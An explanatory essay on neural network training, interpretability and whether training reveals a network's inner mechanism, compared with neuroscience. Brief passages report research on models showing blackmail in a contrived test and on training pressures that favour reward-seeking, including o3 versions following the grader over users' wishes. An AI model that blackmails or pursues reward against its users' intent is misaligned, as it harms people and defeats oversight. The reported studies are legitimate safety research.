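# Whether Training a Neural Network Reveals How It Works Inside, and How Networks Compare with Brains

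## How networks are trained on inputs and outputs

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by a long chain of multiplications and additions, using a large store of adjustable numbers. Programmers write the chain but do not choose the numbers, because for any interesting task nobody knows in advance which numbers would work. An automatic procedure finds them by running the network on an example, measuring how far the output is from the one the programmers want, and altering the numbers slightly to shrink the gap. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." With enough repetitions, the procedure produces programs that recognise faces, translate and write software, but it does not obviously enable anyone to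 explain how those programs work.

### The parts and the procedure

The stored numbers are the network's *weights*, or parameters. The numbers it computes while turning an input into an output are its *activations*. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations differ from input to input. The computation runs in *layers*, each of which takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their elements are called hidden units.

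Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out the arithmetic in a form that is still used. A unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Training also needs a single number, the *loss*, that measures how badly the network is doing. The paper defines it as half the squared difference between actual and desired output, summed over all output units and all examples. *Gradient descent* calculates, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a small distance, set by the *learning rate*, in the direction that lowers the loss.

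### One training step by hand

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input x, one hidden activation h = w₁ × x, and one output y = w₂ × h, so y = w₂ × w₁ × x. A real network would also apply a nonlinear function to h, but the point here holds without one. In this example, both weights start at 1, the input is 1, and the target output is 2. The loss is ½(y − 2)² and the learning rate is 0.1.

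Running the network forward gives h = 1 and y = 1, so the loss is 0.5. The procedure then works backwards from the output, which is why people call it backpropagation:

1. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is y − 2 = −1. The minus sign means that a higher output would lower the loss.
2. Since y = w₂ × h, the slope for w₂ is −1 × h = −1.
3. For the same reason the slope for h is −1 × w₂ = −1.
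4. Since h = w₁ × x, the slope for w₁ is −1 × x = −1.

Each weight moves against its slope, from 1 to 1 − 0.1 × (−1) = 1.1. On the same input, the network now gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.31. A second step takes both weights to about 1.187 and the output to about 1.41. With more steps, both weights settle near 1.414, the square root of 2, though any other pair of weights whose product is 2 would give the same loss.

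The trainer graded only the output, y, and set no target for h, which rose from 1 to 1.1 only because that moved y closer to its target. Training also changed w₁, although w₁ affects the output only through h and w₂. Because grading the output leads to updates in every weight, a network can change throughout without anyone, including the person running the training, knowing what any of the changes mean.

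The training procedure has access to values inside the network, since it had to use h and w₂ to compute the slopes. But it uses them as factors in a product, and the calculation does not depend on what h stands for.

### What the hidden units end up doing

In the two-weight network, h represents little. Hidden units in larger networks can represent more, and the 1986 paper included two examples small enough to analyze in detail. Rumelhart and colleagues stressed that the task does not specify the states of the hidden units. The learning procedure has to determine when they should be active, and therefore what they represent.

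Their first example is a network that takes a row of six on-off inputs and reports whether the pattern is symmetrical about its middle. Training ran through all 64 possible patterns 1,425 times. The trained network used just two hidden units. In each unit, the weights on mirror-image inputs had equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancels to zero. Both hidden units then stay off, and the output unit, which is on by default, reports symmetry. Within each half, the sizes of the three weights were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, though not in that order along the row and not all with the same sign. This gives every possible half-pattern a different sum, so only a symmetrical pattern can cancel. The second hidden unit had the same weights as the first with the signs flipped, so any asymmetrical pattern turns on one of the two, which switches the output off.

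That is a complete account of a *mechanism*, meaning the parts, what each does, and how together they turn inputs into outputs. From it we can predict something that we couldn't learn from a record of the falling loss. If one hidden unit were held off, the network should wrongly report symmetry for exactly 28 of the 64 patterns. This is because 56 of the patterns are asymmetrical and form 28 mirror-image pairs, with each hidden unit detecting one member of every pair.

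The second example used two family trees, one English and one Italian, written as 104 facts such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer". Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate who was Italian or who was a grandparent. After training on 100 of the facts, the network completed the other four correctly. Rumelhart and colleagues drew the weights from the people to the first six hidden units and found that one unit mainly separated English from Italian, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. To make the drawing easier to read, they had shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that only weights that reduced the error stayed large.

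Some terms from current research fit these cases. A *feature* is a property of the input or the task that a network represents in its activations, such as nationality in the family-tree network. A *circuit* is a small set of connected components that carries out one identifiable computation, such as the two balanced units that detect symmetry. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an internal component, made to see its effect on the output, such as holding one of those units off. Usage varies between authors. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, count any interpretable property encoded in the neurons as a feature, while Barez and colleagues also require that it causally affect what the network does.

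In both examples, people learned the mechanism by inspecting the weights after training, which was possible because there were so few weights.

### How far the update reaches in practice

Each update reaches every weight in the two-weight network, but in a large network most of the changes can be too small to show up after rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, followed five language models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights through 400 steps of training on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero slope. But computers usually run these models with coarsely rounded weights, and rounding removes any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value. At the tiny learning rates typical of this kind of training, about 99% of the rounded weights were unchanged after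 a step. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small changes can add up over many steps.

The share of a model's weights that end up changed depends on the kind of training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares models before and after training and reports that training on worked examples typically left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while training by reward left 36% to 92% unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that at least 68.5% of the weights were unchanged in every reward-trained model it covers. These figures depend on how large a difference counts as a change, and *The Path Not Taken* warns that a fixed cut-off can make the unchanged share look too high or too low.

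So the late stages of training may leave most of a network unchanged. This narrows the search for what changed, but even 8% of a 7-billion-weight model is 560 million unlabeled numbers.

### From two weights to a language model

A language model is a network that reads text and outputs a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released with their training data, logs, code and intermediate versions. The largest has 379 billion weights in 61 layers and uses about 24 billion of them for each token. Kimi reports that its K3 model has 2.8 trillion weights.

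The first and longest stage is next-word prediction. The network receives a stretch of text, and the loss depends on the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights as in the worked example. The K2 Team ran this stage on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then on about 1.9 trillion further tokens of more carefully selected text.

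The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, or training on graded answers. The model attempts a task, such as finding something with a search engine, a checking program scores the outcome, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. Miahi and Belilovsky describe the dominant method for models that reason through problems, in which the model produces a group of answers to each question. Each answer's grade is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose one answer in four is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets a grade of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, a right answer reached by bad reasoning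 gets the same grade as one reached by good reasoning.

The K2 Team trained five separate copies of its flagship model in this way, each for a different kind of work. It then merged the weights of the five into a single network, which took a few minutes, and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. In the merge, engineers operated directly on all the weights at once, but they judged the result by how well the network performed, and reported that it kept most of each copy's gains.

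### Shaping, and what it leaves open

In *shaping*, a method of training by reward that the psychologist B. F. Skinner introduced with pigeons, the trainer first feeds the bird for turning slightly towards a spot on the wall, then only for moving closer, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. The trainer gets the bird to do something it might never have done unprompted, without learning anything about its brain. Network training can fairly be called *input-output shaping* because the score likewise depends only on the network's output for a given input. One difference is that Skinner supplied food and the bird's nervous system made its own adjustments, whereas gradient descent computes and makes the adjustment to each weight.

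People can train a network successfully without knowing how it works inside. Gyges writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people completely understand the architecture, the objective and gradient descent, since somebody had to write them as code, but do not deeply understand the numbers that training produces. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, contrasts this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its builders could have stated the meaning of every number in it because they had put each one there for a reason. Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, so people have to investigate afterwards to find the reason for a number, if there is one.

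A common reply is that the same is true of people. Nobody can read another person's thoughts, yet people teach, trust and work with one another. But researchers seem to have more access to a network than people have to each other's minds. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens what they can record to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and they can alter any of it at will. Yet the article adds that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation". Perhaps, then, lack of access was never the main obstacle to understanding either brains or networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same bottlenecks recurring in research on both when researchers try to infer a mechanism from what they observe.

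The researchers closest to this question are far from settling it. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent years trying to fully understand the mechanisms of networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

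## What it means to understand a trained network

People who disagree about whether anyone understands neural networks often agree about the facts but use "understand" in different senses. An engineer may say he understands a model because he can train it to stop an unwanted behavior, while a researcher may say she doesn't understand the same model because she can't identify the purpose of a single weight. Evidence that settles the question in one sense may have little bearing on it in another.

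### Four senses of "understand"

Understanding a network can mean being able to predict its output for an input that nobody has tried, which is the easiest sense to test. It can also mean being able to get the network to do what one wants and repair it when it goes wrong. A more demanding sense requires a description of the algorithm's steps from input to output that is short enough for a person to reason with. Some people mean only that they know the *training recipe* for making such a network, which is the architecture, data, objective and learning rule.

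Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, distinguishes these senses using a thought experiment by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. They imagined an oracle that predicts every observation correctly but never reveals how. They held that it would not count as a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how the predictions arise.

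Something close to this oracle exists for neural networks. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy to find out what the original would output, and so passes the test of prediction almost perfectly. They also do fairly well on control, because they can try inputs until one gives the desired output, or retrain the copy wherever it misbehaves. But they can't point to the faulty part or say what else the retraining changed. They have no description of the algorithm, and they may not know the recipe, which can't simply be read off the weights.

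Knowing the recipe may not be enough to understand why it works. Bakers made good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

De Regt offers a test for the kind of understanding that the oracle lacks. He counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. The small symmetry-detecting network of Rumelhart and colleagues passes this test. Someone who knows that its mirror-image inputs have equal and opposite weights can see that switching on a mirror-image pair will leave its answer unchanged, because the two contributions cancel. Someone with an opaque copy could discover this only by running all the patterns.

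Some neuroscientists would rather change the definition of understanding. Chirimuuta cites Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, who suggested in 2019 that experimenters could measure their understanding of the brain by their ability to control it. Anyone can check that ability, but the proposal would credit the owner of the opaque copy with understanding nearly everything. Chirimuuta rejects it for a similar reason, which is that it replaces explaining why a system behaves as it does with predicting what it will do.

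### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave the standard account of what an explanation of such a system should contain. His book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses to solve it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. A cash register and a child with a pencil both solve the problem of adding prices. They may even use the same algorithm, adding digits from the right and carrying, though one uses electronics and the other a hand and a brain. A machine that counted up one penny at a time would solve the same problem with a different algorithm.

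The symmetry detector is easy to describe at all three levels. The problem is to recognise symmetry. The algorithm is to let opposite weights cancel and check whether anything is left over. The implementation is a computer chip that carries out the multiplications, though a person could do them on paper.

Engineers know the physical level of a large language model in detail because they designed the chips. The algorithm is mostly unknown. The problem level is uncertain too, because the trainers chose the objective, but solving many other problems can give the same scores on the training examples, and the network may have ended up solving one of those. For example, a model trained to predict the next word of a chess commentary might keep track of the board, or it might only have learned which phrases tend to follow which.

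Marr's levels all describe the finished system, so they leave out the training recipe. Lillicrap and Kording's argument, discussed below, is roughly about whether the recipe should have a level too. The other three senses of understanding fit the levels loosely. A compact description of the network's steps is an account of its algorithm, but it is possible to predict or control a network without such an account.

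### When the best predictor explains the least

For a long time, neuroscientists seldom had to choose between predicting and understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, whose equations for the nerve impulse used four variables. The equations predicted the shape of the impulse and explained it as the result of a fast flow of sodium into the cell and a slower flow of potassium out. Chirimuuta argues that prediction and understanding no longer go together, at least in the study of what neurons encode.

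One of the two cases comes from brain-machine interfaces, devices that record from the motor cortex and use the signals to move a cursor or a robotic arm. A program called a decoder infers the intended movement from the firing of the neurons. A decoder that researchers introduced in 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the intended movement points that way, with its firing falling off as the cosine of the angle between the two. The decoder represents each neuron as an arrow in its preferred direction, longer the faster the neuron fires, and adds the arrows up. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 40 times a second above its resting rate, and one that prefers "left" fires 10 times a second above its own, the sum points down and about 14 degrees to the left, which a person can roughly guess without a calculator.

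The model rests on two false assumptions, that typical neurons follow the cosine rule and that their preferred directions are evenly spread, but researchers used it for nearly three decades. The next generation of decoders added a running prediction of where the arm was heading, which smoothed out noise. Then researchers trained recurrent networks, which have feedback loops, directly on neural recordings and intended movements. These networks were faster and more accurate than the best earlier decoder and were less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons. But their builders could not say, even roughly, how firing related to the speed of the intended movement.

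Older models of vision treated a neuron as adding up the light in some regions of an image and subtracting the light in others. They predicted neurons' responses to dots and bars well but did badly with photographs. Surya Ganguli's laboratory trained a convolutional network (the type behind the advances in image recognition) on 25 minutes of moving images, and it learned to predict the responses of cells in the retina. Even when the researchers trained it only on white noise, like the snow on an untuned television, it predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which the older models could not do.

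Chirimuuta attributes the clarity of the older models to four properties. Researchers could draw them as wiring diagrams, the models included explicit assumptions about what neurons encode, their outputs were roughly proportional to their inputs, and a person could write down the function they computed. The trained networks lack all four properties, and Chirimuuta expects this to remain true. If someone extracted the full equation from such a network, it would have so many interacting terms that reading it would give little sense of what happens when one term changes.

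Chirimuuta argues that prediction and understanding conflict in these cases, but accepts that elsewhere in science a single model can be both accurate and clear. The network is a tool for fitting a curve, and its units do not stand for neurons, so even a perfect explanation of how it works would not automatically explain how the brain works.

The prediction that the gap will last is in slight tension with another part of the paper. Chirimuuta holds that understanding does not require a true model. In Chirimuuta's view, the cosine model is false but helps people think about the motor cortex because it leaves so much out. If so, a simplified and partly false model of a trained network might help people think about the network. It would predict less well than the network itself, so the trade-off would remain, but researchers could use the network for prediction and the simplified model for understanding.

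The Transmitter essay uses an example from astronomy to give a practical reason for wanting more than an oracle. Keyon Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to generate tens of millions of artificial orbits, then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict where the planets would go next. It predicted their positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to output the forces acting on the planets, the forces made no sense and implied different laws of gravity for different subsets of the data. Newton's single law, by contrast, also covers tides and falling apples, and engineers can use it to send a rocket somewhere no planet has been. The experiment also tests outputs, so it can't rule out that the network contained something like Newton's law and the extra training failed to reach it, though a patchwork of special-purpose rules seems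 more likely.

### The case for understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that if nobody can compactly describe what a large network does, it may be better to aim for a compact description of how networks come about. They make this argument first for artificial networks and then for brains.

A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can learn what the lines do, and researchers can change them to build systems for other tasks. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all, but nobody can use them to explain how the network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

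The next premise is that meaningful understanding needs a compact description. Lillicrap and Kording base this mainly on the experience of practitioners, who feel that they grasp the short code and can do a great deal with it. The two researchers don't prove the premise, and they leave open that people or other intelligent beings might find ways to reason about things that have no short description.

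Whether a short description exists depends on the task. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. No such short set of rules is known for Go. Lillicrap and Kording estimate the number of reasonably probable Go games at 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, by allowing 800 moves with 100 options at each. Advice that ruled out half of those games would leave about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. Learning a few good rules makes a player better, but there will always be many more rules that matter, and attempts to distil the game into instruction books have largely failed.

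The everyday world is even harder to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that they are red in a famous song, and no one could derive all these facts from a principle. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know roughly 30,000 categories of object and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. They also cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier for a person to understand.

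For now, people understand how to train a network much better than they understand how the trained network works. Lillicrap and Kording see no reason why brains should be different, since a brain also stores what it learns from a complicated world by changing a great many connections. The brain starts with more limited information. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, much of it redundant, and acts through some 20,000 genes, most of which have nothing to do with brains. They therefore advise neuroscientists to study development and learning: the rules by which connections change, the signals that guide the changes, and the large-scale anatomy that genes probably specify. They think mapping the exact connections between neurons is less promising, because those connections are probably a result of learning.

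Many neuroscientists hope to understand the brain at an intermediate level, as physicists understand a gas. Nobody can track every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure describe it well enough to predict and control it. Lillicrap and Kording think this analogy is misleading because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects of events going back to birth.

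### Where the argument is open to attack

The premise about balloons supports less than it seems to. A short text might describe how a person looks things up, even though it could not contain everything the person knows. A telephone directory barely compresses, for example, but the instructions for using it fit in a sentence. The family-tree network of Rumelhart and colleagues stored about 104 facts, yet people could say in a few words what some of its hidden units stood for. Lillicrap and Kording want a description from which someone could build the working system. A less complete description can be enough to find out whether a model checks a claim or merely repeats it.

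Parts of a network may also have compact descriptions even if the whole does not. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who audited neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of them seemed to have one main function, and only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa treats this as a working hypothesis and the most hopeful version of it as highly speculative. Even if Cammarata is right, a model of that size has more than a million neurons. A list of their functions would be very long and would leave out how the neurons work together, although an engineer tracing one fault would need only the relevant entries.

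Another objection is that users and regulators usually want to know what one particular network will do in a new case, and knowing its training recipe is seldom enough to predict that. Chirimuuta argues that people who build networks for neuroscience may know the layers, the number of units and the learning rule without knowing the function that the trained network computes. The same recipe can even produce different circuits when training starts from different random weights.

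The 100 lines of code also leave out the data. Lillicrap and Kording concede that there is no straightforward way to communicate a large dataset, yet the same code can produce a chess player or a translator depending on the data. The code alone therefore determines almost nothing about the finished network, and the data that narrows it down may be as hard to understand as the weights.

Engels and Nanda (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, ran into this difficulty in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* They studied a version of Gemini whose final training consisted only of worked examples. The model showed three unwanted traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Filtering out the training examples that showed a trait often worked surprisingly poorly. The researchers traced much of the date confusion and blackmail to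 the "teacher", the model that had written the worked examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. This gave the researchers a way to control the model through its training data, but they can't explain why it works. They still don't know which examples, or which properties of the examples, pass on the traits despite filtering.

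### Calculating the outcome from the recipe

In 2019, understanding the recipe mostly meant being able to read the code and modify it. Some researchers now want to use the recipe to calculate what training will produce. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging and suggest calling it *learning mechanics*. They see complexity, not secrecy, as the main obstacle, because the whole recipe is explicit and researchers can record every weight at every step.

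Some of the results they review are exact, and one of these applies to the two-weight network from the worked example. Any pair of weights with a product of 2 would have worked in that example, and the starting weights determine which pair training reaches. If the steps are very small, each one changes w₁² and w₂² by the same amount, because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight. The difference w₁² − w₂² therefore stays constant throughout training. If both weights start at 1, the difference is zero, so they must both end at 1.414. If they start at 2 and 0.5, the difference is 3.75, so they must end at about 2.15 and 0.93. Anyone who knows the starting weights can therefore calculate the final ones without running the training.

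Networks of this type with more weights, but still no nonlinear functions, also learn patterns in a predictable order. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, under suitable starting conditions, these networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. In the two-weight case with equal weights, a is the product of the weights and s is the value it has to reach, which is the strength of the pattern. Then a grows at the rate 2a(s − a), slowly at first, fast in the middle and slowly again at the end. If a starts at 0.01, it gets halfway to s at time 1.3 for a pattern of strength 2 and at time 2.3 for a pattern of strength 1, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

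For large networks with nonlinear functions, nobody has results this complete, and the known regularities mostly concern totals and averages. When researchers compute each update from all the training examples at once, the *sharpness* of the loss, which is its curvature in the most curved direction, typically rises and then hovers near 2 divided by the learning rate. That number comes from the behavior of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, where one step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − c × (learning rate). If c is greater than 2 divided by the learning rate, each step overshoots and lands further from the bottom than it started. Also, within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Engineers rely on these *scaling laws* to plan training runs, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge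 that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic cases.

These laws resemble the temperature and pressure of a gas. I don't think this counts against Lillicrap and Kording, since neither they nor Simon and colleagues expect a few summary numbers to show how a network tells cats from dogs. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics and leave the insides of particular networks to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology.

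Other work tries to predict behaviour, mostly for reinforcement learning. *Regret* is the gap between the score an agent earns and the best possible score. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a small simulated grid world, regret did fall in sudden drops while a measure of the policy's complexity jumped. For language models, *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems, and that selecting among strategies sometimes matters more than improving them. Forecasting the result would then require knowing which strategies the pretraining data contained.

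As with the oracle, researchers can forecast a network's weights accurately and still learn little about the algorithm they implement. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen et al. found across 13 models and 10 training algorithms that the dominant part of the weight change grows along a straight line. They could therefore extrapolate the final update from an early stretch of training, which made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

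People deciding whether to trust a model would benefit most from a forecast of its traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. Training by reward makes high-scoring answers more likely, so a trait tends to spread if answers that show it score better on average than answers that don't. If answers that begin by guessing what the grader wants average 0.6, and all others average 0.5, guessing should become more common even though nobody set out to reward it.

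The framework predicts that more varied training, with computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. As a rough illustration, suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds in a single environment. A habit that helps only there and a general strategy of working out what earns reward can each benefit from all 1,000 rounds. If the same 1,000 rounds cover 100 environments, each local habit benefits from only 10, while the general strategy can still benefit from all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, reaches a similar hypothesis from a mathematical toy model. In that model, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it does not is nearly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so each tenfold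 drop in the starting probability requires multiplying variety by a roughly constant factor.

Evidence from actual models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two models were trained differently, so a theory of training pressures could in principle explain both results, but it would have to identify which difference in training matters. Until a theory can do that, the way to find out whether a particular model seeks reward is to test that model.

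## Why the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms

Researchers usually test whether a model has a trait, such as seeking reward, by observing what it does. But many mechanisms can produce the same outputs, and a test of outputs can't tell those mechanisms apart. Philosophers of science call it *underdetermination* when the evidence fits several explanations equally well.

The 1986 symmetry detector of Rumelhart and colleagues had two hidden units, with balanced weights that cancelled whenever a pattern of six on-off inputs was symmetrical. An engineer could instead build a network with eight hidden units, one for each symmetrical pattern, that reports symmetry whenever one of them is on. Both networks would classify all 64 possible patterns correctly, although the first compares the two halves of the pattern and the second matches it against a list. Switching off a single hidden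 unit would reveal the difference, because the 1986 network would then wrongly report symmetry for 28 patterns, while the other would miss one symmetrical pattern.

During training, a network is scored only on its outputs, so two mechanisms that give the same outputs on the training examples get the same score. You therefore can't tell from a good score which of them the network has. Which one gradient descent produces depends partly on the starting weights.

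Testing outputs can still distinguish two mechanisms that agree only on the training examples, if someone finds an input on which they differ. But no amount of testing will separate mechanisms whose outputs agree on every possible input, as those of the two symmetry detectors do.

### From two weights to many

The two-weight network is another case where two trained networks agree on every input. Training it to output 2x moves its weights from (1, 1) to about (1.41, 1.41), or from (2, 0.5) to about (2.15, 0.93). Both resulting networks double any input, but on an input of 1, the hidden activation is about 1.41 in the first, balanced network and 2.15 in the second, lopsided one. If the hidden activation were held at 1, the balanced network would output about 1.41 and the lopsided one 0.93.

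One could fairly object that these are hardly different mechanisms. Both networks multiply by one number and then by another, so in Marr's terms they share an algorithm. The objection is weaker for larger networks, where the hidden units can also represent different things.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out this freedom exactly for networks with one hidden layer, any number of weights and no nonlinear functions. Such a network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, W₁, to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by a second table, W₂, to get the outputs. Suppose a table Q has an inverse, Q⁻¹, meaning another table that undoes it. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the outputs the same, because Q and its inverse cancel, but it can rotate, stretch or mix the hidden activations. In the two-weight network, Q is a single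 number. Multiplying the first weight by about 1.52 and dividing the second by the same number turns the balanced network into the lopsided one.

The full set of solutions is often even larger, because inputs may contain information that is irrelevant to the task. The hidden layer can carry this information as long as the output weights cancel it.

Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose a solution that performs the task perfectly but whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. Someone who studied how similar the hidden activations were to one another would find the structure of the elephant rather than that of the hierarchy.

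They then looked for requirements that would force the hidden layer to reflect the task. Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noisy inputs does this, because both depend only on the product of the two tables.

Noise in the weights, by contrast, affects the balanced and lopsided versions of the two-weight network differently. If each weight is off by a small random amount, the average squared error on an input of 1 is nearly proportional to w₁² + w₂². That sum is 4 for the balanced network and about 5.5 for the lopsided one, so the noise causes less error in the balanced network. In larger linear networks, the solutions that best resist weight noise all have the same pattern of similarities between hidden activations, and the training data determine that pattern. If we knew that a network had been under pressure to resist such noise, we could therefore infer something about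 its hidden activations.

Nonlinear networks have similar freedom, although nobody has fully described it. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified any training image. Other changes leave the outputs exactly the same, such as copying a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding units whose outgoing weights are zero.

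Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an elephant. The mathematics covers every solution, including those that are hard to reach, and the digit network organised its hidden activations by class before anyone tampered with it. So the elephants show that correct outputs don't determine what happens inside a network, but they don't show how much ordinary networks differ from one another.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

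*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that had reached the same outputs by different routes. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation from 15 pictures on the screen. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. The site set no target, and visitors chose whatever looked interesting. Their choices eventually produced a picture of a skull.

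The researchers rearranged this network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights by gradient descent to match the skull's colour at every pixel, and it produced a picture that looks identical to the original.

Because the input is only a position, each hidden unit's activations across all positions also form a picture, and a person can look through all of these pictures. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry does not seem to appear until the output layer, and the 12 layers before it contain a disorderly patchwork.

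Kumar and colleagues also varied the weights one at a time. In the bred network, changing some of the weights altered the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, while the rest of the picture stayed recognisable. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that meant nothing to a viewer. The researchers call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that ought to be independent interfere with one another.

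Kumar and colleagues still found the disorder when they looked beyond single units. A network can spread information over combinations of units, so pictures of single units might miss order in the trained network. To check for this, they drew the main directions of variation in each layer and changed many weights at once in random directions.

The cause of this difference is less clear. The bred network grew from smaller ones and never had a fixed target, so its history differs from the trained network's in several ways, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent must produce such disorder. They examined only a few small picture-drawing networks in depth, and their suggestion that large language models have the same problem is a hypothesis. But the two skull networks differ in much more than the scale of their weights. The bred network mostly computes a feature once and uses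 it on both sides of the skull, whereas the trained network appears to build the sides separately.

### Differences that appear only when networks learn again

Hidden differences can matter even to someone who cares only about outputs, because they affect how the outputs change when the weights change. Suppose the balanced and lopsided networks, which give the same output for every input, now have to learn to output 3x. On an input of 1 they both output 2, so the slope of the loss with respect to the output is −1 for both. After one training step with a learning rate of 0.1, the balanced network outputs 2.42 and the lopsided one 2.57.

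Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, studied this effect in "low-rank" recurrent networks, in which all the feedback connections follow one simple pattern, so a few numbers can stand in for thousands of weights. If the network has no nonlinear functions, ten numbers are enough. Four of them determine the network's activity and outputs. The other six don't affect what the network does now, but they affect how it learns.

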